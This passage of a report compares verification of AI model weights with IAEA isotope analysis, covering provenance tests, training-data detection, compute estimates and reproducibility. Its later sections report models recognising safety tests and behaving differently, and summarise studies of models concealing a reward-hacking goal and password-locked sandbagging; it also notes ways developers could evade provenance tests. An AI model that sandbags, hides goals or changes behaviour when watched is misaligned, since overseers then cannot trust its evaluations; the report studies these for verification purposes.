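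Few of the developers whose models are in these collections were trying to hide anything. Zhang and Goldstein deliberately damaged two models until the models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam, and the signal that MDIR detects stayed above 99 percent of its maximum. But a developer with something to hide would choose changes that leave the model working, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some alterations might escape their method.

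### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025 an analysis of a model's weights led to a public accusation against Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted a paper about it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In that paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei had not trained the model from scratch. They believed it had copied the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from its rival Alibaba, into a larger design and then continued training.

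To calculate their statistic, PDF, they took the standard deviation of the weights in one kind of attention matrix in every layer, which gave them a curve with one point per layer. They rescaled the curve so that only its shape mattered, and calculated its correlation with the same curve from the other model. A correlation of 1 means the two curves have the same shape. For the four kinds of attention matrix, Pangu and Qwen had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared were between 0.3 and 0.7.

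They also looked at models with a known history. Alibaba had turned a small Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, and the two models' curves were similar, which suggests that the statistic can survive such a conversion.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that somebody had since deleted the analysis from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

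The accusers' second piece of evidence was a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. According to Yicai, Huawei's lab replied that it had used other open-source code in line with the usual rules. The notice is weak evidence of where the weights came from, because a developer can borrow the program that runs a model without borrowing its weights.

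The main objection to the statistic is that it may also flag unrelated models. It reduces each matrix, which may hold millions of weights, to a single number, and two smooth curves of such numbers can easily resemble each other. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have a correlation of 0.98, although all they share is that they rise. If the spread of the weights changes with depth in a similar way in many models, high correlations will be common. Yoon and colleagues also calculated p-values, but these differ in meaning from those of Zhu and colleagues. A small one shows that two curves are unlikely to match by chance, not that two models share a random start.

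Later tests of the statistic gave mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein found that it classified 99.6 percent of pairs correctly on LeaFBench. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared models from different developers with models of different sizes from the same series, and found that the two groups' scores overlapped considerably, even around the best dividing line, 0.92. Their scores are on a rescaled axis, so Pangu's 0.927 can't be compared with them directly. But the overlap suggests that a fairly high score can have a cause other than copied weights, such as a similar design or training method.

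The correlation between Pangu and Qwen is unusual enough to need an explanation, but it does not prove that Huawei copied the weights. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin". Outsiders could examine the weights of both models because both companies had published them.

An agreement on training runs would reverse the incentives in this dispute. Huawei wanted to show that its model was unrelated to an older one, whereas a developer hiding an undeclared run would want to show that its model was only a fine-tuned version of a declared one. A method that finds relationships where none exist would then help that developer, and one that misses real relationships would cast suspicion on honest developers.

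### Traces of the training data

A laboratory may also want to know whether a model learned from a particular text. Testing for this is called membership inference. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the original method was to train several imitations of the model, some with the text and some without, and see which ones behaved more like the model itself. This is very expensive for a large model. Most methods instead rely on models' tendency to predict text better if they have seen it before.

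The simplest score is the average surprise per token:

surprise = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A low score may mean that the model was trained on the text or that the text is full of stock phrases, so the laboratory has to compare the score with those of similar texts the model can't have been trained on.

For large pretrained models the difference is usually small. A model may train on a given text only once among trillions of tokens, which leaves little trace. It is also often unclear whether a text counts as part of the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may largely overlap with one inside it, as when dozens of websites carry the same news story. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) also attributes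 the difficulty of detection to the size of the training data and such overlap.

The error rate depends on the model, the text and the comparison texts. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) concludes that the methods have had limited success with pretrained models and work markedly better on fine-tuned ones. Even a low rate of false alarms can make a weak method useless. Suppose a test correctly flags 5 percent of the texts a model was trained on and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If the laboratory checks 10,000 texts and the model was trained on 100 of them, the test will correctly flag about five and wrongly flag about 99.

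The laboratory can do better by testing a whole collection of texts together. Suppose the texts a model has seen score lower on average than comparable new ones by a twentieth of a standard deviation. That gap is far too small to notice in one text, but the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so with 3,600 texts the gap is three times the uncertainty. The comparison texts must match the collection very closely. If they are slightly newer or more technical, for instance, that difference alone could produce the same gap, and a larger sample would only make the laboratory more confident in a wrong answer.

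Fine-tuning data is easier to detect, partly because the laboratory may be able to compare the model with its parent. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the two models at the points in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning has usually raised the probability of the correct token at those points.

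A laboratory could learn much more with the developer's cooperation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact statistical tests of whether one model is independent of another. The tests are expensive to run and require the first model's training data, which developers may refuse to share because of copyright claims or competition. If the training run was undeclared, the laboratory wouldn't know which data to ask for.

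### The amount of computing

As a formula, the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model processes. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives the breakdown behind the six. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

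For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The same model trained on 24 trillion tokens would be just above it. The two files would be the same size, because training changes the values of the weights and not their number. The laboratory can read N from the file, but it has to infer D.

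The range of possible values for D is wide. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists estimates for several open models, including three with about 8 billion weights:

| Model | Tokens (D) | Operations (C) |
|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Llama 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

A laboratory that knew only the number of weights could be wrong by a factor of 36.

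Researchers who publish such estimates generally take D from what developers report. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) combines a model's structure with details from its documentation and related papers. *Limite 1B* (2026) also relies on public reports for other developers' models, and warns that its figures are estimates and cover different training stages for different models. This approach works when the developer is honest, but the documentation for an undeclared training run will be missing or false.

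The weights contain some hints about D, the number of training tokens. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the eigenvalues of the weight matrices, numbers that describe how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. After training, a few eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest, and the way the values tail off can indicate which layers have had relatively too much or too little training. But this only compares layers and does not give the number of tokens. The pattern also hardly changes after pretraining, so it would probably not reveal a large amount of computing done later. No published method appears to recover D from the weights alone.

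A laboratory could try to estimate how much training a model had from its abilities, but the gains from extra training become small. Suppose that training on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion reduces a model's prediction error by 0.6 percent. If cleaner data can reduce it by 1 percent, the laboratory can't tell a longer run from one with cleaner data, even though only the longer run crosses the European threshold.

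An estimate based on a correct value of D would still omit some computing. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and then learns from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight operations per weight for each token of those answers, or ten if a second model serves as a reference. Another method, distillation, trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher), which also has to process the training text. If a model with 400 billion weights teaches one with 8 billion, the teacher performs about 800 billion operations per token, while the student's training takes only 48 billion. The student's file shows only the student's size, so an agreement would have to specify whether the teacher's computing counts.

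To test a claim of fine-tuning, the laboratory only has to estimate the later training, because it has the supposed parent and can measure how much the weights have changed. Chen and colleagues report that the directions in which the weight matrices act most strongly can reveal differences in the amount of later training data. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest how rough such a measure might be. They expressed the similarity between parent and descendant as the number of standard deviations above the average for unrelated models. Two descendants trained on about 700 billion extra tokens scored 250 and 183. A third, trained on 5.5 trillion extra tokens, still scored 135, easily enough to identify its parent.

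That last model shows how a developer could truthfully declare which model it started from and still hide a large training run. Training about 7 billion weights on 5.5 trillion extra tokens takes roughly 2.3 × 10²³ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. With 70 billion weights, the same extra training would take 2.3 × 10²⁴. The laboratory could confirm that the model came from the declared one, but inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of what the developer's chips were doing, to find out how much training came afterwards.

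## Is repeating a weight analysis like repeating an isotope measurement?

When two laboratories find highly enriched uranium on swipes from the same spot, the IAEA can largely rule out laboratory contamination or a miscalibrated instrument as the cause. Two laboratories that examined the same AI model's weights would agree even more closely, often to the last digit, but their agreement would be weaker evidence. The serious errors in a weight analysis come from the method and its assumptions, so laboratories that use the same method will make the same errors.

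| | Isotope measurement of a swipe | Weight analysis of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | A cloth with a little unevenly spread dust, some of which the analysis uses up | A file that anyone can copy exactly |
| What a second laboratory gets | Usually another cloth from the same spot | The same numbers |
| Main threat to the sample | Accidental contamination | A developer who swaps or edits the file |
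| What the laboratory reports | A ratio of atoms | A similarity score or a p-value |
| What gives the result its meaning | Physics and certified reference materials | Comparison models and assumptions about training |
| Scatter between repeats | About 1 to 5 percent for a single particle | Almost none for stored weights, but sometimes a lot for text the model writes |
| Sources of shared error | Reference materials and sampling kits | Methods, code and comparison models |
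| Hiding the sample's origin | Works for ordinary dust | Fails for well-known models |
| Reaction to being tested | None | Possible if the laboratory runs the model |

### Copying the sample

Bulk analysis burns the whole swipe cloth, and a replicate swipe may by chance have picked up none of the enriched particles. A weight file can be copied exactly, and analysis does not use it up, so ten laboratories can each examine the entire model, and another can examine it again in twenty years with a better method.

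Laboratories can confirm that they have the same file by comparing the cryptographic hashes of their copies. A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, and changing any one of them changes the hash. If two laboratories then disagree about the model, the disagreement can't come from how the evidence was divided between them.

The hash shows that the copies match, but not that the developer handed over the right file. A developer can choose which file to provide and can alter it beforehand, whereas a plant can't fully control where its dust settles, and the inspector chooses which surface to wipe. Changing the order of the hidden units, for example, gives the file a new hash and defeats the faster test by Zhu and colleagues. In this respect a weight file is like a sample from a hot cell, which the plant's own operator takes and packs.

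A developer may also have honest reasons to keep several versions of a model. For example, it may round the weights to fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Nearly every number in the file then changes slightly, and comparing their hashes can't show that the two files contain practically the same model.

### A measurement and an inference

An isotope ratio has a true value, the number of one kind of atom divided by the number of another. The measurement is also "traceable", meaning that a chain of reference materials, each with a stated uncertainty, links it to an older standard. The laboratory can therefore work out how far off its result may be.

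A weight analysis also produces a number that others can check. Anyone with the weights of Pangu and Qwen can recalculate the correlation of 0.927 between them, far more precisely than a spectrometer can measure a particle. Deciding what the number means is harder. A particle with 60 percent uranium-235 proves that somebody enriched uranium, because such particles don't occur naturally. A correlation of 0.927 is good evidence of copying only if unrelated models rarely have one so high, and a laboratory's estimate of how often they do depends on which models it has compared.

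Suppose the unrelated pairs in one laboratory's collection have an average correlation of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A score of 0.927 is then 2.8 standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 0.2 percent of unrelated pairs would score that high. Another laboratory has collected models with more similar designs, whose unrelated pairs average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The same score is 1.6 standard deviations above that average, and about 6 percent of unrelated pairs would reach it. Both laboratories have measured the model correctly, but the second would estimate the chance of a false alarm to be more than 20 times as high as the first would.

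If a test shows that two models are related, a laboratory looking for undeclared training still has to find out which came first and how much training separates them. Somebody then has to compare the answer with what the developer reported. The result of that comparison can change even if the weights don't, because a developer can turn an undeclared run into a declared one by correcting its declaration.

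Similarly, a finding that nuclear material is enriched doesn't establish that it was undeclared, and the IAEA leaves that judgment to its evaluators. Laboratories that examine AI models should likewise report scores, p-values and the comparison models they used, and leave the verdict to people who can see the developer's declarations and other records.

The meaning of a score can also change over time. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the natural ratio will stay practically the same for as long as the IAEA exists, whereas training methods change every few years. The p-values of Zhu and colleagues are exact only if training treats all hidden units alike. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, breaks the simplest form of this condition. Zhu and colleagues extended their proof to cover dropout, and they note that developers of language models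 typically no longer use it. But a future technique might break the condition in a way that no proof covers, and the test would still give a p-value that looked exact.

The laboratory can make the p-values more dependable by shuffling the units of the declared model, whose training records inspectors may be able to check. The guarantee against false alarms needs assumptions about only the model that is shuffled, so if the suspect model is independent, the p-value is valid however its developer trained it. This doesn't help when the p-value is high, because the developer may have reordered the suspect model's units to hide a relationship.

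Comparison models also become outdated. The 21 models in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment all have the architecture of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. An isotope laboratory can use a well-kept reference material for decades, but a laboratory for AI models would have to keep adding new models and remeasuring its error rates.

### Why the order of addition matters

Some tests run the model as well as read its weights. In these tests, two laboratories can get different results from the same file and the same question, because computers round numbers as they add them.

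They store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for AI models, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. The computer has to round anything in between up or down. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show the effect by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

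(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 ≈ 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 ≈ 1 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1

If the two small numbers are added together first, their total is just large enough to raise the sum to the next available value, but if they are added to 1 one at a time, the sum stays at 1 because each is rounded away.

A model performs billions of additions to produce each token. To save time, the chip splits long sums into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and then combines the results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists several factors that can change the order of these additions, including the type of chip, the number of chips, the program that performs each operation and that program's settings. Laboratories could easily differ in all of these. A model with a trillion weights at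 two bytes each needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and one laboratory might use 32 chips while another used 64.

The order can also change between runs on the same machine. A server usually processes requests from several users together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the programs on the chip may split the same sum differently when the batch size changes. A user can therefore get a different answer to the same question because other people were using the server.

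### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traced these differences mainly to changes in batch size. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the article found this explanation mostly wrong. When a chip repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, it gave exactly the same result every time.

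Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. A model normally picks each token partly at random, but here it always took the most probable one, so in theory every answer should have been the same. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to where they give Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so once two answers differ, they tend to differ more as they continue.

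Thinking Machines then replaced the programs for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three kinds of operation in which the batch size affected the order of addition. The new programs add the numbers for a given request in the same order whatever else is in the batch, and with them all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. The slowdown matters to a company with millions of customers but hardly to an inspection laboratory. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the fix was added to SGLang, a program for running language models, by its developers.

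### Different chips

The fix doesn't guarantee that two different types of chip will produce the same output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes, again without deliberate randomness, to test how much each of these factors matters.

The differences were largest for models that write out long chains of reasoning. For one such model, with 7 billion weights, accuracy on 30 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, across the 12 combinations when run with 16-bit arithmetic. The standard deviation in the length of its answers was about 9,000 tokens. For the two models that answered without such reasoning, the standard deviation in accuracy was below 2 percentage points.

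Tiny rounding errors can have such large effects because two tokens are sometimes almost equally probable. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run, "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the model's output differed from that point on.

Yuan and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, removed the variation on the 30-problem test. On two other tests it left a standard deviation of less than 0.4 points. They built a program that stores the weights in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in 32 bits. This makes it rare for a rounding error to change a token, but it doesn't make the calculations identical.

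Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested that program on three generations of NVIDIA chips. None of the seven matrix multiplications they tried gave exactly the same result on all three chips, although the differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output. They then wrote a version in which only the dimensions of the matrices determine the order of addition. With this version, all seven multiplications gave identical results on the three chips and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as before.

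The method covers most, but not all, of a model's arithmetic. Attention, for example, still uses other programs, which might behave differently on different chips. All three chips also came from NVIDIA. A multinational network would probably include laboratories with chips from other makers, so it couldn't yet count on identical results whenever its laboratories run the same model.

### Reading the weights or running the model

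For tests on the stored weights, these rounding differences hardly matter. Each feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1-8B has about 59 million weights, and a laboratory can use the sum of their squares to calculate how widely they vary. With 64-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in that sum is less than one part in 100 million, whatever the order of addition. If one laboratory calculated a correlation of 0.927, every other laboratory would therefore get 0.927 too. The tests also generate no text in which a small error could grow, and a laboratory that isn't serving customers doesn't need to split sums differently from one run to the next.

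A test on stored weights may still involve deliberate randomness. Suppose that in the shuffle test by Zhu and colleagues, 5 percent of all possible shuffles would score at least as high as the original order. A laboratory that tries only 99 shuffles could easily get a p-value anywhere between 0.02 and 0.10. With 9,999 shuffles, nearly all results would fall between 0.045 and 0.055. Two laboratories can remove this random difference between their results by using the same list of random numbers.

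Other tests run the model on a fixed text and record its internal responses or the probability it gives each token. REEF and most tests for traces of training data work this way. Rounding affects the results slightly, but the differences can't build up from one answer to the next because the model doesn't write anything. If rounding changed each token's probability by about 1 percent in a random direction, the average surprise over 1,000 tokens would change by only about 0.0003.

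The laboratories do have to give the model exactly the same text. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the software for one Llama model automatically added the current date to the model's instructions. When a series of runs went past midnight, the model received different text even though the question was the same. As a result, up to 37.6 percent of prompts seemed to give different results on different chips, but the chips agreed when the date was held constant.

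Tests on a model's output are the hardest to repeat, but they may be the only option if the developer does not share the weights. The tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* can link a model to another developer's training run using only the text it produces. They need either a large amount of that text or a set of comparison models trained specially for the test.

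Two laboratories comparing a model's generated text shouldn't expect identical answers. They should collect many answers, calculate averages and report uncertainties, much as isotope laboratories do when they measure several particles. Yuan and colleagues recommend this for tests of a model's abilities if the laboratory can do enough runs. But if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the laboratory can't control the chips or the batch size. When its results change, it may not be able to tell whether the cause was rounding, chance or a different model served under the same name.

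A laboratory that has the file should therefore start with the stored weights and use fixed texts for tests that require running the model. It should use generated text for questions it can't answer with the other tests.

### When two laboratories make the same mistake

Repeating a stored-weight test exactly is still useful. If the second laboratory runs the same program on the same file with the same random numbers, it should get the same result. A different result means that somebody used the wrong file, made a mistake or falsified a report. A laboratory that misreports a weight analysis can't blame the sample, whereas a laboratory that hides enriched uranium can claim that its swipe didn't pick up the particles.

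An exact repeat can't show that the method works, though. Suppose each of two laboratories has a probability p of wrongly concluding that an innocent model came from undeclared training. A fraction b of these errors has a shared cause, such as a bug in a program that both use, and affects both laboratories at once. Each laboratory makes its other errors independently. Shared causes mislead both laboratories with probability bp. Each makes an error of its own with probability (1 − b)p, so the chance that both do is the square of that. The probability that both are wrong is therefore about

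bp + ((1 − b)p)²

If two laboratories are each wrong in 1 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.01 percent of cases. If a tenth of their errors have a common cause, the figure is 0.11 percent, about eleven times as high. If nine tenths do, it is 0.90 percent, only slightly lower than the 1 percent for a single laboratory.

Adding more laboratories of the same kind doesn't remove the errors they share. When a tenth of the errors affect every laboratory, a third laboratory reduces the chance of a unanimous mistake only from 0.108 to 0.100 percent. Without shared errors, it would reduce that chance from 0.01 to 0.0001 percent.

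The formula also applies to models that a laboratory wrongly clears. Suppose each of two laboratories misses 20 percent of models from undeclared runs. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same model in 4 percent of cases. If they share half their errors, the figure rises to 11 percent.

Isotope laboratories share some errors too. The clean laboratory at Seibersdorf prepares all the sampling kits, so a contaminated batch of cloths could cause errors at every laboratory that received cloths from it. A mistake in a reference material could do the same. But bench contamination and random variation in atom counts arise separately in each laboratory, so b is probably fairly small for isotope measurements. It is close to 1 when two laboratories run the same weight analysis on the same file.

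Nobody appears to have measured b for different methods of weight analysis, and doing so would take many tests. With p at 1 percent and b at 0.1, two laboratories that each examined 1,000 innocent models would share only about one error. They would have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of sharing none, and in that case they might wrongly conclude that their errors were independent.

### What should differ between laboratories

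Having each laboratory write its own code is probably the cheapest way to reduce shared errors. Zhu and colleagues have published theirs, which makes their test easy to repeat but also means that any bug in it would affect every laboratory that used it. Cooper and colleagues found a bug of this kind in Yuan and colleagues' program, which was supposed to store all the weights in 16 bits but kept one of the vocabulary tables in 32. The mistake only wasted memory, about a gigabyte for a model with 8 billion weights. Running the program again would have repeated it, but a laboratory that wrote its own program from the published description would have had a better chance of noticing it.

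Writing separate code doesn't correct a flaw in the method. If unrelated models often have similar curves of weight variation, ten independent programs will all calculate the same misleading 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen. A second laboratory should use a method that looks for a different trace. For instance, one laboratory could compare the order of the hidden units, and the other could compare the products of weight matrices.

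The second method also has to be reliable. REEF found only 30 percent of the related pairs in Zeng and colleagues' collection, so it would fail to confirm most correct findings. Methods that seem different may also miss the same cases. For example, several methods that test for inherited weights could all miss a model that learned by imitating another model's answers.

Laboratories should also choose their comparison models separately. If they all set their thresholds with the same collection, they will all misjudge a new design that isn't in it. Each laboratory needs some models that the others don't have, including recent ones. A shared set would still help them find out whether a disagreement comes from the method or the collection.

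Separate teams matter most for decisions that analysts make themselves, such as which layers to compare, where to set a threshold and whether to report an odd result. But two teams that use the same code, method and comparison models have few such decisions left to make. Using different chips helps even less when a test only reads the weights, because the results would differ only by rounding errors.

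A network could therefore ask one laboratory to repeat the analysis exactly, to check the file and the first laboratory's honesty. Another laboratory could test the conclusion with a different method, using its own code and comparison models. If the two methods disagreed, the evaluators would have to find out why. A zeta score wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because a correlation and a p-value don't measure the same thing.

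### Recognising a coded model

Code numbers do little to hide the origin of unusual uranium, and they would do even less for a well-known AI model. If a developer has published a model's weights, a laboratory can compare the coded file's hash with the public file's. Changing a single weight would change the hash, but the model's dimensions and vocabulary might still identify the model.

The analysis can also reveal where a model came from, as Zhu and colleagues' test did for Miqu-70B, which had leaked earlier. A laboratory that can trace a suspect model to its parent can use the same test to trace a model identified only by a code.

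If the inspectorate reordered a model's hidden units to disguise it, this would destroy the evidence that the faster test relies on, and a laboratory could still recognise the model with the more robust test. Relabelling a bag of dust doesn't destroy evidence, because it leaves the dust unchanged.

A closed model is harder to recognise if the laboratory has never seen it or a relative of it. But to check whether a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a declared one, the laboratory needs both, and recognising either may reveal the developer. The inspectorate could include several unrelated models under code numbers, so that the laboratory wouldn't know which comparison mattered. This would add work and would help only if the laboratory didn't recognise the suspect model.

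A national laboratory would therefore often know or be able to guess whose model it was examining. To prevent favouritism, the network would have to rely less on code numbers and more on having laboratories in other countries repeat the analysis exactly.

### Models that notice a test

Unlike dust, an AI model can behave differently when the text it receives looks like a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 model before its release. In 96 percent of the runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

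Neo Research found the same ability in two other developers' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results, but telling it the test's purpose shifted them substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was incorrect. All six models also did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test can make a model look less safe than it is.

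A small experiment with a newer model had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task they could complete by cheating. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days, this comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

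Anthropic has also looked for signs of test awareness inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's finding that such signs were connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic said little or nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

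A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't affect an analysis that only reads the stored weights, because the model never runs. It could distort the result if a laboratory estimates the amount of training from the model's abilities. A model that did worse because it recognised the test would appear to have received less training, which would help a developer hide an undeclared run. Two laboratories that used the same questions could both get this misleading result, so they would do better to write their questions separately and make them resemble ordinary use.

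## What would replace blind samples and reference materials for AI models?

The IAEA can test a laboratory with uranium particles of certified composition and with blind control samples. A network that examines weights would need AI models whose training history is just as well established. A few such reference models already exist, and researchers have run several blind tests with models they had deliberately altered. In most of these tests, the task was to find a hidden behaviour rather than an undeclared training run, but the organisers met many of the problems that a network would face.

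### Models with a known history

A network could train reference models itself and record every step, including the random starting weights, the order of the data, the code and the number of tokens. It could also use fully open models, whose developers publish the training data, code and logs as well as the weights.

One such family is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release, which included hundreds of checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training. It names Pythia and BLOOM as the most open families until then. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens and again released with their data, code, checkpoints and logs.

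A laboratory can use these checkpoints to test a method for estimating how many tokens a model has learned from, because the logs record the correct number for each checkpoint. Checkpoints from one run are less useful for testing whether a method can recognise unrelated models, since they all share the same starting weights.

Outsiders can check a fully open model's training history, for instance by resuming training from one checkpoint and seeing whether the result is very close to the next checkpoint. If the network trains a model in secret, outsiders have to trust the network's records. But a laboratory can recognise a published model, so only a secret one can serve as a blind control. A network would therefore need open models for developing methods and secret ones for testing laboratories.

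Laboratories can be more certain of a reference model's history than of a reference particle's composition. Training tokens can be counted, while the certified amount of uranium in a Jülich particle has an uncertainty of 18 percent. Laboratories can be much less certain that a reference model resembles the models inspectors care about. A certified particle behaves in a spectrometer much like any other particle of the same size and composition, but a method that works on a model with 1 billion weights may fail on one with 500 billion.

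### What reference models cost

*Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of a recent fully open model with 32 billion weights at $2.75 million. This assumes a price of $2 per hour for each of 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips over about 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model.

The rule of six operations per weight for each token gives a rough estimate for other sizes. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

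| Reference model | Operations | Cost of one | Cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | $170 | $50,000 |
| 32 billion weights, 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | $480 million |
| A model at the EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | $14 million | $4.2 billion |

A network could easily afford to train hundreds of small models from scratch, but not hundreds of large ones, so it would have to show that results on small models also hold for large ones.

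Methods that find hidden behaviours in small models may not work as well on large ones. TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, looked for trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says that weight analysis worked best on smaller models and much less well on large, complex ones. When a network has far more weights than its task needs, the traces of a trojan are hard to find among the spare ones.

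Tests of whether two models are related might not have this weakness, because a larger model has more hidden units to compare. But the largest models also differ from small ones in design and training. Companies keep many of the details secret, and a network can't build a reference model with a training technique its laboratories don't know about.

The network could borrow large models instead of training them. If two companies each lent a model along with its training records, the network would have two large models from separate training runs without paying for either. The companies would have to trust the network with their weights, though. A network might use small models to measure error rates and a few borrowed ones to check whether those rates hold for large models.

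### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Four teams then searched for the goal without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

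Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 19 and 99 percent. The exercise also couldn't measure false alarms, because it included no problem-free model that a team could wrongly flag. A team that knows the answer can't take the test again.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added models that were not sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test to hide an ability). A "red team" prepared five models. Two did badly on some tasks unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

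The rules ensured that each model behaved as labeled. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task. A harmless model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from on any task.

A "blue team" then had to give a probability of sandbagging for each model. To win, it needed to give every sandbagger at least 90 percent and every harmless model no more than 50 percent, and to support its accusations with clear evidence. It first had 160 person-hours, during which it could question the models and examine their internal responses but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly, accusing all three harmless models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, compared with the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

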